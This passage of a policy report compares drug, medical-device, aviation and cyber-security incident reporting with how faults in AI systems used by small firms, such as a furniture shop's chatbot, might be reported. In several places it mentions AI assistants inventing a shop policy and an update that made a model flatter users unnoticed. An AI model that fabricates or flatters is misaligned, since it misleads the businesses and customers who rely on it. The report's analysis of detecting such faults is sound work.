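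A device can also become less accurate because its patients change. An AI tool that learned from patients in New York may do worse in California, where different illnesses are common. Babic and colleagues point out that nobody can report this as an adverse event in the current system. Doctors who find the tool unhelpful may ignore it, in which case neither the manufacturer nor the FDA hears about the problem.

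Adding a box for "declining accuracy" to the form would help only if somebody had measured the decline, but many American hospitals had not tested their predictive models locally. Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers should instead send the FDA updates every three months if they have significantly changed the training data or the conditions in which people use the device. If AI providers sent similar notices, the furniture shop's owner could put the 30 test questions to the chatbot again after each change.

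Researchers have trouble finding reports about AI medical devices because the standard names for medical devices include no codes specific to AI, according to *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*. Few reports describe near misses, either. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis of 266 reports about machine-learning devices, in which 16% described actual harm and only 4% near misses.

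### Why pilots report their own mistakes

Aviation collects near-miss reports on a much larger scale. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had narrowly avoided the same mistake on the same approach. They told their company, which warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the airline whose plane crashed.

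The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with a national reporting programme, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the body that could take away their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System on the FAA's behalf. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can use it.

Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can normally avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of the violation from another source. This protection does not cover crimes, accidents, or anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares a report.

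Analysts with experience as pilots, controllers or mechanics read the reports and may phone the reporter for more details. If they see a hazard, such as a confusing runway sign, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it. NASA also publishes a monthly newsletter and a searchable database, so people can see that somebody reads their reports. The system receives around 100,000 reports a year and has collected more than two million.

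The number of reports is not a reliable measure of how often pilots make mistakes, because reporting is voluntary and some people report mainly to protect their licences. NASA can still learn a lot from a single good report, because an unclear sign that confused one crew may confuse the next.

It would be hard to get similar results from shop owners. A pilot knows the assigned altitude and can read the actual one from an instrument, and a second pilot and a controller may also notice any difference. A shop owner who asks an assistant about employment law has no comparable way to check the answer. Pilots also fly for a living and are trained to recognise hazards, whereas using a chatbot is a small part of running a furniture shop.

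An owner also has less to gain from reporting because they have no licence to protect. But an owner who fears a penalty for misleading customers might report a policy the AI invented if the regulator promised not to fine firms that had corrected the error and compensated everyone affected. None of the AI reporting channels described earlier offers this protection, although some allow anonymous or confidential reports. It would do little to encourage reports of flattery, because the owner has usually broken no rule and may not have noticed the flattery.

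### Small firms and hidden computer attacks

Computer security is the closest match for AI because small firms buy software they could not have built and may not be able to see its most serious problems. DSIT and the Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) covers 2,112 British businesses and gives results by size. In this table, micro firms have fewer than 10 employees, small firms 10 to 49, medium firms 50 to 249 and large firms 250 or more.

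| Size of business | Identified a breach or attack in the last year | Of those, took action to prevent another | Reviews the security risks of its immediate suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | 42% | 58% | 12% |
| Small | 46% | 69% | 22% |
| Medium | 65% | 74% | 30% |
| Large | 69% | 84% | 48% |

Smaller firms might suffer fewer attacks or notice fewer of them. DSIT and the Home Office say the gap may indicate poorer identification and reporting in smaller firms, which may have less sophisticated monitoring. One large business told the researchers that it blocked more than 1,000 phishing attempts a week, which it knew only because its software counted them.

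But large firms also have far more people to attack. Most identified breaches involved phishing, in which staff receive fraudulent emails or arrive at fraudulent websites. Suppose each employee independently has about a 10% chance of receiving an attack that the firm identifies, which would give a five-person firm its 42% chance of identifying at least one. At that rate, a firm of 250 would almost certainly identify at least one. Only 69% of large firms did, so the difference in staff numbers could explain the whole gap, even if small firms are no worse at noticing attacks.

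Another survey result is weak evidence against a large difference between small and large firms in noticing attacks. If small firms identified only the attacks that did damage, damage should be more common among the attacks they reported. Among businesses that identified a breach, 19% suffered a negative outcome such as stolen money or lost access to files, and this share did not differ by firm size. However, a firm that never discovered a theft of customer data would count as having neither a breach nor a negative outcome.

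Both explanations are probably partly right, and a survey of what firms have noticed can't show how much each one contributes. Researchers could find out by sending the same harmless fake phishing emails to firms of different sizes and counting how many staff recognised them. They could run a similar test for AI by planting faulty answers in the chat logs of small and large firms.

Of the businesses that identified a breach, 40% reported their most disruptive one to someone outside the organisation. This figure isn't comparable with the 6% for drug reactions, because it covers only the worst breach each firm noticed, while the 6% also covers reactions that no doctor recognised. The survey doesn't split the 40% by firm size.

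Among the businesses that kept their worst breach to themselves, 72% said it was not significant enough to report. Another 10% did not know whom to tell, and 5% thought reporting would make no difference. A shop owner who has corrected a returns policy invented by an AI system would probably also think it too minor to report. Clearer reporting channels for AI would help firms that don't know whom to tell, but many more firms would need a reason to report a problem that seems trivial to them but may be happening in hundreds of other shops.

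Firms that did report mostly told someone who might help them directly. Among those that told anyone besides their IT provider, 26% told their bank or credit card company and 11% told their internet or network provider. Fewer than 0.5% told the National Cyber Security Centre, the government body that advises on such attacks. A small firm with an AI fault would presumably also contact its software supplier before considering an incident database.

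### When outsiders tell the victim

Many victims of computer attacks learn about them from someone else. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers attacks that Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, investigated in 2025. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of these attacks. They first heard from an outside body in 34% and from the attackers in 14%, often through a ransom demand. The median intrusion went undiscovered for 14 days, but the median for espionage was 122 days.

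Mandiant's clients had suffered attacks serious enough to call in specialists, and many are probably large. Small firms with less monitoring might depend on outsiders even more. They can get a good deal of help, though, as 44% of micro businesses have an external cyber security provider. Antivirus software also helps, because it can recognise a malicious file that a security company has already seen in an attack on someone else.

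AI faults are harder to handle this way because the same output can be wrong at one firm and right at another. An assistant that quotes a 60-day returns policy may be correct in one shop and mistaken in the next, whereas a malicious file is malicious on any computer. A provider could more easily warn firms about faults in the model itself, such as an update that made it flatter users, and list the affected dates so that firms could reconsider advice they received then. Attackers who want a ransom eventually announce themselves, but no comparable event alerts an owner to a sycophantic assistant.

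Some policymakers want a broader reporting system for AI, like those in other fields. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called adverse event reporting a critical first step towards assessing the benefits and costs of regulation, and pointed to medicine as a model. The table compares the systems in other fields with their nearest equivalents for AI.

| System | Who notices | Why they report | Who pools the reports | What it tends to miss | Nearest equivalent for AI |
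|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous drug reports | Doctors, pharmacists and patients | Concern for patients, professional duty | National regulators | Small increases in common illnesses | Complaints to providers, mostly hidden from outsiders |
| Sentinel | Analysts searching records | No report needed | FDA | Harm that never enters a record | Providers' searches of conversations, usually without outcomes |
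| MAUDE | Manufacturers, care facilities and users | Mostly legal duty | FDA | Declining accuracy and other faults visible only across many cases | EU reporting duties for high-risk AI, not yet in force |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Pilots, controllers and other trained staff | Limited protection from penalties, safer flying | NASA | Mistakes that nobody recognised | Confidential forms, but no protection from penalties |
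| Computer security | Staff, software, outside bodies and attackers | Getting money back or practical help | Banks, security companies and government agencies | Intrusions that stay hidden | Flaw reports and status pages, with few warnings to individual firms |
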